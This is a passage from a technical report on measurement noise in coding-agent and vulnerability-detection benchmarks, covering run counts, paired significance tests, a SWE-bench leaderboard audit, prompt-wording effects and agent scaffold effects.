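Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts prediction noise and data noise. Measuring prediction noise is enough when only these particular tasks matter, as in a driving test with a published list of questions. Most people who read a coding score want to know how well the agent codes beyond these tasks, so they need a measure of both. Wang therefore objects to the error bars in the Terminal-Bench paper, which cover only the variation between runs.

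SWE-bench's tasks come from 12 Python projects, so the wider error bar of 2.2 points covers other issues from similar projects, but not a company's own Java code.

### The number of runs on a fixed set of tasks

If only the benchmark's own tasks matter, the number of runs needed depends on the run-to-run standard deviation, s. Suppose an evaluator runs two systems n times each and compares their average scores. Each average has a standard deviation of s/√n, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). If the systems were equally good, the difference would exceed 1.96 times this figure only 5% of the time, so the evaluator treats a difference as real only if it is larger than that.

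Now suppose one system is truly better by d. The observed differences then scatter around d, and 80% of them pass the threshold if d is 0.84 standard deviations above it. That requires d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n), or

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this formula to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they measured on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the number of runs needed for each system. The row for 3 points uses the same formula.

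| True difference | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 points | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Stricter standards also require more runs. With s = 1.5, the number needed to detect a 2-point difference rises from 9 to 14 if the evaluator accepts only a 1% risk of a false alarm, or to 15 if the evaluator instead wants a 95% chance of detecting the difference.

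With a single run of each system and s = 1.5, the threshold is 4.2 points. A system that is truly 2 points better exceeds it only 15% of the time, and scores lower than the other system 17% of the time. When it does exceed the threshold, the observed lead is more than twice the true one, so significant differences found in small experiments tend to be too large.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, one configuration of an agent beat another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks, almost entirely because of a 0.300 lead on one of them. After three more runs of each, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035 (95% confidence interval −0.0005 to 0.0074), and the two configurations tied on the task where the lead had been 0.300.

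The smallest numbers in the table are too low unless the evaluator knows s. Someone who runs each system twice and estimates s from those four scores needs a difference of 4.3 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to reach the same 5% level. Wang recommends estimating s from the results on individual tasks, as the earlier formula for changed verdicts does. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, the estimate based on totals had about 500 times the variance of the one based on tasks. The task-based estimate assumes that tasks vary independently.

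The same reasoning applies to a search for one known vulnerability, where each run either finds it or doesn't, so the variance is p(1 − p). In Heelan's test, o3 found the kernel flaw in 8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 3%. If those are the true rates, confirming the difference would take (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.05², or about 320 runs of each model.

### Comparing results task by task

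Two systems that attempt the same tasks share the luck of the draw. If the benchmark contains many hard tasks, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes much less. Miller therefore recommends computing the difference on each task and then the standard error of those differences. The variance of the overall difference is

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / N

where Var(A) and Var(B) are the variances of the two systems' results across tasks. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when both systems succeed and fail on the same tasks. An unpaired comparison leaves it out.

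Suppose agent B performs exactly like agent A, except that it always solves 10 of the 125 tasks that A never solves. B's true score is then 2 points higher. The table gives the standard error of the difference between their scores, in percentage points, including chance variation in both the attempts and the choice of tasks.

| Comparison | One run each | Ten runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
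| Unpaired | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Paired | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

B's 2-point lead is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. In the unpaired comparison, the lead would not be expected to reach that threshold, however many runs the evaluator does. In the paired comparison, ten runs should be enough, because the lead is then about 2.5 standard errors.

Wang found the same pattern in real results. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, prediction noise in paired comparisons was usually larger than data noise, so averaging several runs helped a lot. On HumanEval, a typical pair of models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs, by 8 points in a paired one, and by 2 to 4 points in a paired one that also averages out prediction noise. Averaging helps most when the models are closely related. For two versions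 trained from the same starting point, data noise on SWE-bench Verified was only about a sixth of prediction noise.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging over repeated runs. Miller shows that it can replace variation between attempts (prediction noise) with variation between tasks (data noise). For example, the model may start to always solve a task that it used to solve 60% of the time, and never solve one that it used to solve 40% of the time. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, are consistent with this. Prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

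For a single run of each system, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It ignores every task on which the systems agree and counts those that only A solved (b) and those that only B solved (c). If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the test asks how often b + c tosses would come out at least as unevenly as they did. As a rule of thumb, the difference is significant when

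|b − c| > 1.96 √(b + c)

The two runs of Qwen3.7 Max described earlier disagreed on 53 tasks, 32 in favour of one run and 21 in favour of the other. Flipping a fair coin 53 times would give a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time, so the test gives no evidence of a difference, which is correct because both runs used the same model.

McNemar's test also works for vulnerability detection if there is a fixed list of known flaws that each system either finds or misses. It doesn't work for F1 or precision, which are not averages over tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a paired bootstrap for these scores. The evaluator draws codebases at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, keeps both systems' results for each one, and recalculates both F1 scores. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference between the two scores depends on which codebases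 the benchmark contains.

Readers of a model announcement usually have two percentages and no results for individual tasks. They can still estimate whether the gap is significant because, according to Wang, the standard error of a paired difference on many benchmarks is about the same as the binomial standard error of one score. At 75% on 500 tasks, that standard error is 1.9 points, so a gap needs to be about 3.8 points to be significant. At 60% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, it needs to be about 10 points. If the approximation still holds at 97% on SWE-bench Verified, the required gap is 1.5 points, almost twice the distance between first and third place on Vals AI's list.

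### Related tasks, small benchmarks and many comparisons

These formulas assume that each task is a separate draw. If several tasks come from the same source, an agent that does well on one will probably do well on the others, and the benchmark contains less information than its size suggests. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. For each pair of tasks in the same group, it multiplies the two deviations from the average score, and it adds these products to the ordinary variance:

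SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/N²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different tasks i and j within a group. If results within groups are unrelated, the products cancel out and the standard error stays the same. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, grouping the questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows how clustering can increase the number of questions needed to tell two models apart. Two neighbouring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap reliably. But the lead was concentrated in a few of the 14 subjects, and accounting for clustering by subject raised the number to 13,621, more than the test contains. SWE-bench's tasks come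 from 12 projects, so the same problem could arise for anyone who wants to generalise to other projects, but 12 groups are too few to measure the effect well.

Kotawala also calculated that, in 40 comparisons between older open models, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. Kotawala attributes the unpaired calculation to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is for paired comparisons.

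Small benchmarks are a further problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual error bars are too narrow, often dramatically so, on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In an extreme case, if an agent solves all 30 tasks, the binomial formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent were certain to solve the next 30 too. The paper offers alternatives, including Bayesian ones, that avoid this.

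A leaderboard also involves many comparisons. At the 5% level, 29 comparisons between equally good systems would produce one or two false alarms on average. The Holm correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons.

### An audit of the SWE-bench leaderboards

SWE-bench's maintainers publish every submission's result on each task, which makes paired tests possible. *Coding Agents Have Converged*, the September 2026 study, used these results to audit 254 submissions without running any models. It applied McNemar's test to each pair of adjacent submissions in the top thirty, or among all submissions where there were fewer than thirty. "Test" refers to the original SWE-bench.

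| Split | Tasks | Submissions | Score range of those tested | Neighbouring pairs | Pairs the test could separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 134 | 8.8 points | 29 | 0 |
| Lite | 299 | 84 | 21.1 points | 29 | 0 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 18.3 points | 11 | 0 |
| Test | 2,294 | 24 | 52.4 points | 23 | 14 |

On Verified, none of the 29 pairs was close to a significant difference, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. In the median pair, the two systems' totals differed by only one task, although they had different results on 61 tasks. For that difference to be significant, one system would have to solve at least 39 of those 61 tasks and the other at most 22, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 percentage points.

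The result for neighbours is not very surprising, because the thirty submissions span only 8.8 points and so are 0.3 points apart on average. The ranking does separate some submissions that are further apart. Of the 435 possible pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly, and 41 still did after the Holm correction. The success on Test is due both to its larger number of tasks and to the wider spread of its submissions, which score from 0.2% to 52.6%, with a median gap of 42 tasks between neighbours.

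The leaders are hard to separate because they solve mostly the same tasks. The top two submissions each solved 396 tasks, and 378 of those were the same. In a typical pair of leading systems, the stronger one solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved, compared with the 77.4% expected from their scores alone. Only the 164 tasks mentioned earlier (33%) distinguish at least two of the top ten systems, whereas 94% of tasks distinguish at least two of all 134 submissions.

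Removing the tasks on which the leaders agree does not help. When the study rescored the top thirty systems on the 209 tasks that distinguish the top twenty, the range of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the test still did not separate any adjacent pair, because it already excludes tasks on which the two systems agree. Adding more tasks of the same kind is impractical, because the benchmark would need about 26,000 to separate a typical pair near the top. About 900 could be enough if the new tasks produced disagreements that favoured one system by 60 to 40.

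The study suggests publishing tiers rather than ranks. Its rule produces three tiers of 8, 12 and 10 submissions, or two tiers of 19 and 11 after the Holm correction, so the boundaries depend on the method. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) instead proposes giving each model a range of possible ranks.

The audit is limited to submissions from 2023 to 2025, which score at most 79.2%, so it doesn't include the strongest 2026 models. It also has only one run of each submission. If tasks vary independently, McNemar's test already accounts for chance in the individual attempts, but it can't detect a problem that affected a whole run. A significant difference between two submissions also doesn't show which model is better, since the same model's score varied by as much as 29.8 points between scaffolds.

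### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A test can fail to separate two systems because they are equally good or because the experiment is too small. The median pair on Verified has a gap of one task and 61 disagreements. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.9 to +3.3 points, so the data are compatible with either system being about 3 points better.

Treating two systems as equal because a test can't separate them also leads to contradictions. A test may fail to separate the 1st system from the 10th, and the 10th from the 20th, but find a clear difference between the 1st and the 20th, so the three can't all be equal.

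To show that two systems are practically equal, an evaluator has to choose a margin in advance, such as 1 point, and show that the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within it. The leaderboard audit set no margin, so it makes no claim of equality. With s = 1.5 and two systems that really are equal on a fixed set of tasks, an evaluator needs about 39 runs of each for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 1 point of each other, using the usual 90% interval.

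### More tasks, more runs or a cheaper subset

If adding a new task takes no more effort than repeating an old one, adding the task is better, because it reduces the random error from both the attempts and the choice of tasks. The advantage can be small when the systems are similar. For agents A and B, doubling the number of tasks would cut the paired standard error from 1.7 to 1.2 points, and a second run on the same tasks would cut it to 1.3. Since someone has to write and check every new task, repeating the run is usually more practical.

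Repetition has diminishing returns, though. In Miller's example, the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. Two attempts per task reduce the variance of one system's score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. Even if repeated attempts removed all randomness from the scores, detecting a 3-point difference between two such systems with a correlation of 0.5 would take about 727 tasks, nearly 50% more than SWE-bench Verified has. Miller gives 969, but that figure uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference, where the paired formula gives 1/12.

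This is impractical for developers who want to test every change to an agent. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) proposes using a few tasks whose single-run results best predict the full score. The method starts from DeepSWE, a benchmark with 113 long tasks and four published runs per task for each of 50 model configurations. For each task, it picks one run per configuration at random and calculates the correlation between those results and the full benchmark scores. After 10,000 repetitions, it ranks the tasks by a pessimistic estimate, the correlation that 95% of the repetitions exceed. It then works down the ranking, adding each task that still fits the budget.

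When DeltaSelect gives each attempt partial credit for the share of fail-to-pass tests it passes, only 22 of the 113 tasks have a pessimistic correlation of at least 0.5. With pass-or-fail grading, 11 do.

In Conn's main example, Claude Opus 5 scores 20.3 points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash on the full benchmark, and the published runs of the two cost $3,064. Conn calculates that one run of each on nine selected tasks would cost $113 and give a p-value of 0.047. This is a projection from the same published data that Conn used to select the tasks. Because the projected p-value is so close to the 0.05 threshold, a real test would fail to reach significance about half the time. Detecting a 20-point gap also doesn't require four runs of the full benchmark. One run of each model on 109 tasks would cost $741, with a projected p-value of 0.004, so it is fairer to compare the $113 with $741 than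 with $3,064. Conn has not compared the selected tasks with nine chosen at random.

Conn then used eight tasks to revise an agent's instructions over 13 evaluations, which cost $28 in total. The final version was cheaper than the original on all eight tasks, and the total cost per evaluation fell by 58% (p = 0.008). Eight tasks were enough to show a saving this large and consistent, but too few to show whether the agent's score had really improved. It rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Repeatedly revising an agent on the same tasks can also tailor it to those tasks.

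Conn keeps some changes without statistical proof, for example when a change fixes a known fault and does not obviously hurt the score. One run is reasonable for such a decision because the developer can easily reverse it. One run is also enough when the gap between systems is large. By Wang's shortcut, one run of each system on 500 tasks has at least an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points or more, but with 89 tasks the difference may have to be about 15 points. For closer comparisons, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends at least three runs per system. It also advises deciding beforehand what difference would change the decision, and giving no verdict if the experiment is too small to detect that difference.

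## How much does the wording of the prompt change a score?

A prompt combines the benchmark's problem, such as a programming task or a function to check, with the evaluator's instructions. Researchers have reworded both while keeping the model and tools the same.

A new wording also means new attempts, so some results would change even if the wording had no effect. If an evaluator tries several wordings with r runs of each, the variance between their average scores is expected to be

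σ²(wording) + σ²(run) / r

where σ²(wording) is the true variance between wordings and σ²(run) is the variance between runs with the same wording. An evaluator who never repeats a wording can't separate the two.

### Edited programming problems

Early studies suggested that code generation scores were sensitive to changes in the prompt. *ReCode* applied more than 30 types of meaning-preserving edits, mostly to short problems like those in HumanEval, and scores fell substantially. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) cites later work by Larbi and colleagues, in which ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete task descriptions cut pass@1 by 20% to 40%.

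In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer problem statements are equally fragile. They edited the 164 HumanEval problems and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems in three ways, then ran ten models once on each version at temperature 0. The table gives the change in pass@1 in percentage points.

| Edit | HumanEval: average of ten | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | LiveCodeBench: average of ten | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
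|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −9.7 | −9.7 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −7.3 | −6.7 | −0.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Typos and broken formatting | −1.1 | −3.0 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.7 | −0.4 |

The largest drops come from edits that remove information rather than reword it. For example, one HumanEval problem is to insert a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list, and the edited version leaves out where in the list to insert it. A function's name can also carry information. When Akli and colleagues paraphrased the HumanEval descriptions but kept the original function names, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose by 0.6 points. The 6.7-point drop appeared only when they changed the names too.

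LiveCodeBench problems repeat much of their information across the description, the constraints and the worked examples. Akli and colleagues think this is why the edits barely changed the scores. But the ten models averaged only 24% on the original LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 73% on HumanEval, so their scores also had less room to fall.

The LiveCodeBench totals hardly moved, but many individual results changed. With vaguer wording, an average model solved 41 problems it had failed before and failed 43 it had solved. Those changes affected 8% of the problems, while 11% of SWE-bench Verified tasks changed when Qwen3.7 Max simply ran twice. Akli and colleagues interpret the near balance as helpful and harmful effects cancelling out, but two runs with identical wording would also produce about as many changes in each direction.

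The study ran each prompt only once, on the grounds that temperature 0 would give identical results. That is doubtful for the two models accessed through an API, and even a perfectly repeatable model can produce different output after a trivial edit to the prompt. McNemar's test can still show whether results changed more often in one direction than the other. On HumanEval, scores fell significantly for all ten models when a requirement was removed, and for seven when the wording was made vaguer. On LiveCodeBench, vaguer wording had no significant effect on any of the models.

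Akli and colleagues also claim that some problem statements mislead models, so making them vaguer helps. In one example, a model asked to find the shortest route through a set of cities chose the wrong algorithm when the statement included an upper limit on road lengths, and the right one when the limit was removed. Their evidence is 69 LiveCodeBench problems that at least two models solved only after the wording became vaguer. But if each model's improvements fell on problems at random, about 58 problems would meet that condition. For problems that at least two models solved only after requirements were removed, chance would give about 31, and the actual number was 27.

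On 15 problems, at least three models did better with vaguer wording, compared with about 6 problems expected by chance. A few of the original problem statements may therefore be misleading, but the same pattern would appear if many models solved some problems only some of the time.

### Several attempts with each wording

*COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions of one sentence in the instructions on the same problems. The sentence told the model to solve the problem effectively, to pass all tests, to write fast code, or to pass all tests with fast code. Three models wrote 64 programs for each of 50 contest problems, 16 per version. The main score was the percentage of tests that a program passed.

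For o4-mini-high, the four averages ranged from 94.7% to 96.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. Variation among programs for the same problem would alone produce a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so there is little sign that the instruction mattered. Claude Opus 4's averages ranged from 70.9% to 73.2%, a spread that chance could also explain.

The wording of the prompt had its clearest effect on code speed. Claude Opus 4 passed 37.2% of the efficiency tests when told to write fast code and 33.6% when told to focus on correctness. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the instruction to write fast code described what the tests measured.

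*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) compares repeating one prompt with using altered versions of it to generate candidate programs for LiveCodeBench problems. Averaged over three runs of each method, the altered prompts scored lower in all three model configurations, by 0.9 to 1.6 points. Their scores also varied more between runs, by up to 1.7 points compared with 0.9 for the unaltered prompt.

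A larger change in the generated code does not necessarily change the score more. *Code Roulette* (2025) found that typos altered the programs four models generated much more than synonyms or paraphrases did, but it measured how similar the programs were and did not test whether they worked. Akli and colleagues found that typos had the smallest effect on HumanEval scores.

### Leading questions about vulnerabilities

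The wording of a prompt can shift the threshold at which a model classifies code as vulnerable. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, measured this with eight models and 870 C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable. They paired each function with several prompts and left the code unchanged.

In one pair of prompts, the task differed: the model had to verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines in the reassuring version, and to identify potential violations in the alarming one. Another pair had the same question but different opening sentences. The reassuring sentence said that recognising safe code prevents unnecessary delays, and the alarming one said that missing a vulnerability could lead to a security breach.

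The table shows, in points, how much recall and the false positive rate (the share of safe functions that the model labels vulnerable) rose with the alarming version.

| Model | Task: recall | Task: false positives | Opening: recall | Opening: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29.7 | 25.7 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 10.6 | 36.3 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 30.4 | 30.4 | 25.5 | 29.9 |
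| GPT-5.2 | 11.5 | 13.8 | 21.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 7.6 | 19.9 | 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 13.6 | 18.7 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Shahriar and colleagues repeated the experiment three times on 360 of the functions with every model except Gemini. The run-to-run standard deviation averaged 3.3 points, and the effect of both pairs on recall was clearly above zero for all seven models.

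The alarming prompts made the models answer "vulnerable" more often but did not make them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Recall and false positives rose by nearly the same amount, and precision stayed close to 50%, which is what guessing would give on this data. Even at 50% precision, raising recall from 60% to 80% lifts F1 from 0.55 to 0.62, so a paper could report a better detector after changing only the prompt.

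A grader that checks only the label also gives credit when the model's reason is wrong. In a related test, Shahriar and colleagues told the models who had supposedly written the code. When told it was a senior security engineer, GPT-5.2 correctly labelled nine vulnerable functions that it had otherwise called safe. It identified the actual flaw in only two of the nine, partly identified it in two more, and described a nonexistent flaw in the other five.

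An earlier scan result in the prompt can affect a score as much as the question does. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall was 28 points higher when it was told that an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when it was told the analysis had marked the code safe. GPT-5.2's recall was 9 points lower. A benchmark that passes scanner output to the model therefore partly measures how the model reacts to that output.

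Small samples make the effect of a prompt harder to see. When Angermeir and colleagues repeated a GPT-3.5 study, precision varied so widely between runs of the same prompt that comparing two prompts with one run each could have made either prompt look better.

### Renamed variables and surrounding code

The code under review is also part of the prompt, and an evaluator can rewrite it without changing what it does. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applied four edits of this kind, including reversing a comparison, and most models then detected fewer flaws. *SoK* (2025) found that renaming reduced detection in every model it tested, and that a model's accuracy on the original code was a weak predictor of how well it handled the edits.

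Some edits can also improve detection by removing names or other surface features that had misled the model, according to *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025). A benchmark score therefore depends partly on how the original programmers named things, and the direction of that effect is hard to predict.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (January 2026), by Feng of Replit, tested whether AI-based scanners find secrets, such as passwords or access keys, that a programmer has left in the code. Replit's product builds applications from written requests, and the scanners came from two of its competitors. Sowers (2026) describes the experiments in *Why AI Can't Audit Its Own Code, and What Should*. Each scanner was run ten times on each piece of code. One scanner found a secret stored in a variable called `key`, but neither found it when it was part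 of the text on a web page.

According to Sowers, there is less evidence for the claim about renaming. Feng remarks that changing `key` to `myValue` can change the model's verdict, but reports no results for that variant. The comparison Feng did test changes more than the style of the code, because visitors can see text on a web page but not necessarily a variable.

In the same experiments, one scanner often found a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, when the prompt named that type of flaw. Its results were inconsistent when the prompt asked for a general security review. Replit sells a competing scanner, and Sowers works for a security company. Feng calls the work an informal case study.

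The amount of code in a prompt can matter more than the prompt's wording. When Heelan gave o3 nearly four times as much code, it detected the known kernel flaw in 1 of 100 runs, down from 8. If the amount of code made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about 3% of the time. Some detectors select the relevant code first. *LLMxCPG* (2025) gives the model only the code along relevant execution paths and removes comments, so editing or deleting a comment cannot change the result.

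### Rewording compared with a simple rerun

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet at temperature 0 to decide whether suspicious agent skills were really vulnerable. An agent skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. The researchers ran this classifier three times with one prompt and also tried three phrasings of the prompt on the same skills.

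Of 200 skills, 11 (5.5%) got different verdicts in identical runs, and 18 (9.0%) got different verdicts with different phrasings of the prompt. Seven skills were in both groups, compared with the one expected by chance. This overlap supports Liu and colleagues' view that these are borderline cases whose verdicts any disturbance can change.

The difference between 5.5% and 9.0% is weaker evidence that rephrasing itself adds instability. Eleven skills changed only with the phrasing and four only on a rerun. If the two kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. Without the rerun, all 18 changes would have looked like effects of the prompt.

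The effect on the study's main result is small. Liu and colleagues report that 26.1% of skills are vulnerable, and estimate that this figure would shift by about 1.4 percentage points even if every unstable verdict flipped.

### An instruction that matches the grader

Sometimes a sentence in the prompt changes the score because it helps the model avoid a mismatch with the tests. For example, Epoch AI's prompt for SWE-bench Verified instructs models not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, an agent might rename a method while fixing a bug and update the project's tests to match. Its code would work and pass the updated tests, but the attempt would fail because the grader uses the benchmark's tests, which still call the method by its old name.

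The instruction gives the agent a reason to keep names and data formats that existing tests rely on. Without it, the score partly measures whether the agent guesses that it should keep them. Epoch AI does not report how much the instruction changes the score. Its prompt closely follows the one used for the benchmark's "bash only" leaderboard, which removes one possible reason for the two sets of scores to differ.

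### Are newer reasoning models less sensitive?

Epoch AI argues that the prompt typically has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks. Its own evidence is the GPT-OSS test on GPQA-Diamond described earlier, in which changing the prompt and temperature moved the score no more than repeating the same run did. GPQA-Diamond is too small to rule out an effect of several points, and the result provides no direct evidence about code.

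The coding evidence partly supports the claim. The instructions in COMPASS barely affected o4-mini-high's correctness, and typos made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5-mini lost 5.4 points on HumanEval when Akli and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions and kept the function names. It also had the largest drop of the ten models on LiveCodeBench when the prompt left out a requirement, which reasoning cannot reliably recover.

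For vulnerability detection, Shahriar and colleagues found the five open models about 6 times as sensitive as the three commercial ones to the author's reputation, but only 1.7 times as sensitive to leading questions. Changing the opening sentence still moved GPT-5.2's recall by more than 20 points. The two groups differ in much more than reasoning, and the prompts limited explanations to ten words, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning helps. A direct test would run one model with reasoning on and off, using several wordings and several runs of each.

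The evidence is thinnest for agents. In the coding experiments described here, the model writes a single program. An agent can reread the problem, run the code and correct a misunderstanding, but it can also build on that misunderstanding for hundreds of steps. Epoch AI says that changing the prompt can have a large effect on agent benchmarks, but its figures compare whole scaffolds, which differ in their tools as well as their prompts.

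## How much does the agent scaffold change a score?

Two agents that use the same model can score differently because the scaffold determines what information the model receives and what actions it can take. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved the score by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI doesn't name the scaffolds or give the number of runs in its article, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large. The highest run-to-run standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured was 1.8 points. At that level, two runs of the same agent differ by more than 5 points only about one time in twenty.

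Other experiments that held the model fixed have found anything from no detectable difference to gaps of more than 25 points.

### What the scaffold controls

The scaffold supplies the model's general instructions and tools. Anthropic's Claude Code has 18 tools and OpenAI's Codex has 21, according to *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*. The instructions and tool descriptions take up about 13,000 tokens in Claude Code and 11,000 in Codex before the model reads the task. mini-SWE-agent has only one tool, which runs shell commands. A specialised tool can prevent mistakes such as a badly formed edit, but a long list of tools takes up context and gives the model more chances to pick the wrong one.

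Some scaffolds also control the order of work. *Pairing Matters* (2026) distinguishes scaffolds that let the model choose every action from those that lead it through fixed stages, such as finding the faulty code and then writing a patch. Fixed stages may keep a weak model on track, but they can stop a strong one from going back to look at another file.

At each step, the scaffold sends the model the history of the attempt. This history grows with every command until it fills the context window, the most text the model can read at once. Some scaffolds then end the attempt. Others shorten or summarise the older material, which makes room for more work but can remove a detail the model needs later.

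Limits on steps, time and tokens stop attempts that are making no progress, but also some that would have succeeded. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) looked at 81 attempts that had run out of time and found that 22 had already produced a patch that passed the tests. The score therefore depends on whether the evaluator grades such patches or counts the attempts as failures.

Scaffolds also differ in whether they retry a failed request, continue a response that was cut off at the length limit, or make several attempts at a task and submit one. Many of these choices are defaults that users never see. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of post-production work, records the exact version of each scaffold because the version determines the sampling settings, instructions, length limits, retry rules and tool descriptions.

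### When the context window is small

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) measured how much the handling of history can affect a score. Lewis compared two configurations of one scaffold on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In the baseline, the model received the full history at every step, and the attempt ended when the history no longer fitted in the context window.

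The other configuration shortened old tool outputs once the history filled half the context window. It left the four newest outputs intact and kept only the beginning and end of older ones, halving the space for an output each time its age doubled. When the model kept repeating a failing command, the configuration also told it to try something else, and it corrected a few predictable command errors. The table shows how many of the 169 tasks the model solved.

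| Context window (tokens) | Full history | Shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest window, 34 tasks succeeded only with the shortened history and 5 only with the full history, a difference far too large to be chance. With the largest window, shortening the history gave no advantage. The smallest window reduced the number of tasks solved with the full history by 59, and shortening the history recovered about half of that loss. These comparisons between windows are approximate because Lewis tested the three sizes at different times.

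At 20,480 tokens, three other open models also solved more tasks with the shortened history, 1.6 to 2.4 times as many. Chance could explain the increase for one of them, Nemotron (p = 0.06).

The baseline is weak because it stops when the context window is full, whereas products such as Claude Code compress their history. The 17-point gain therefore comes from having some way to handle a full window, and switching between two commercial products would probably change the score much less. Lewis also tested all the changes together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from shortening the history. The result matters most to evaluators who run open models on their own computers, where limited memory may force them to use a small window.

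### Swapping one product for another

*HarnessTax* (2026), by Pan, Yang and colleagues, paired seven models with Claude Code, Codex and a smaller scaffold called pi. The success rate barely changed with the scaffold, but the cost of similar results differed by up to a factor of five. *The Harness Margin Opportunity* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's account of the study, reports that none of the 42 comparisons between scaffolds showed a significant difference in quality. GPT-5.6 Sol cost 71% less with pi than with Claude Code.

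HarnessTax could easily have missed moderate differences in success between scaffolds. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, it used 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Lite and Terminal-Bench 2.0, with three attempts at each task. If 13% of verdicts change when an evaluator repeats a run, two scaffolds would have to truly differ by about 11 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The strongest pairing also solved 97.8% of its attempts on the SWE-bench Lite tasks, which left almost no room for a better scaffold to help.

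In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared changing the scaffold with rerunning the same agent. They tested seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a typical change of scaffold altered the verdict on 13% of tasks, the same share as a rerun. Changing the model altered the verdict on 26%.

They also ran four of the models on most of the remaining tasks. The table gives the percentage solved, with two figures where they ran an agent twice.

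| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1 | 82.7, 84.0 | 78.2 | 69.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1 | 82.7, 80.9 | 79.3 | 71.5, 70.3 |
| OpenCode | 93.4 | 82.9, 84.3 | 70.1 | 66.6 |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (90% confidence interval −0.9 to +1.2). This is stronger evidence that the two scaffolds score similarly on average than a non-significant test would be, because it rules out an average difference of more than about a point in either direction. The scores for Claude Opus 5.5 cover 391 tasks, and those for the other three models cover about 445.

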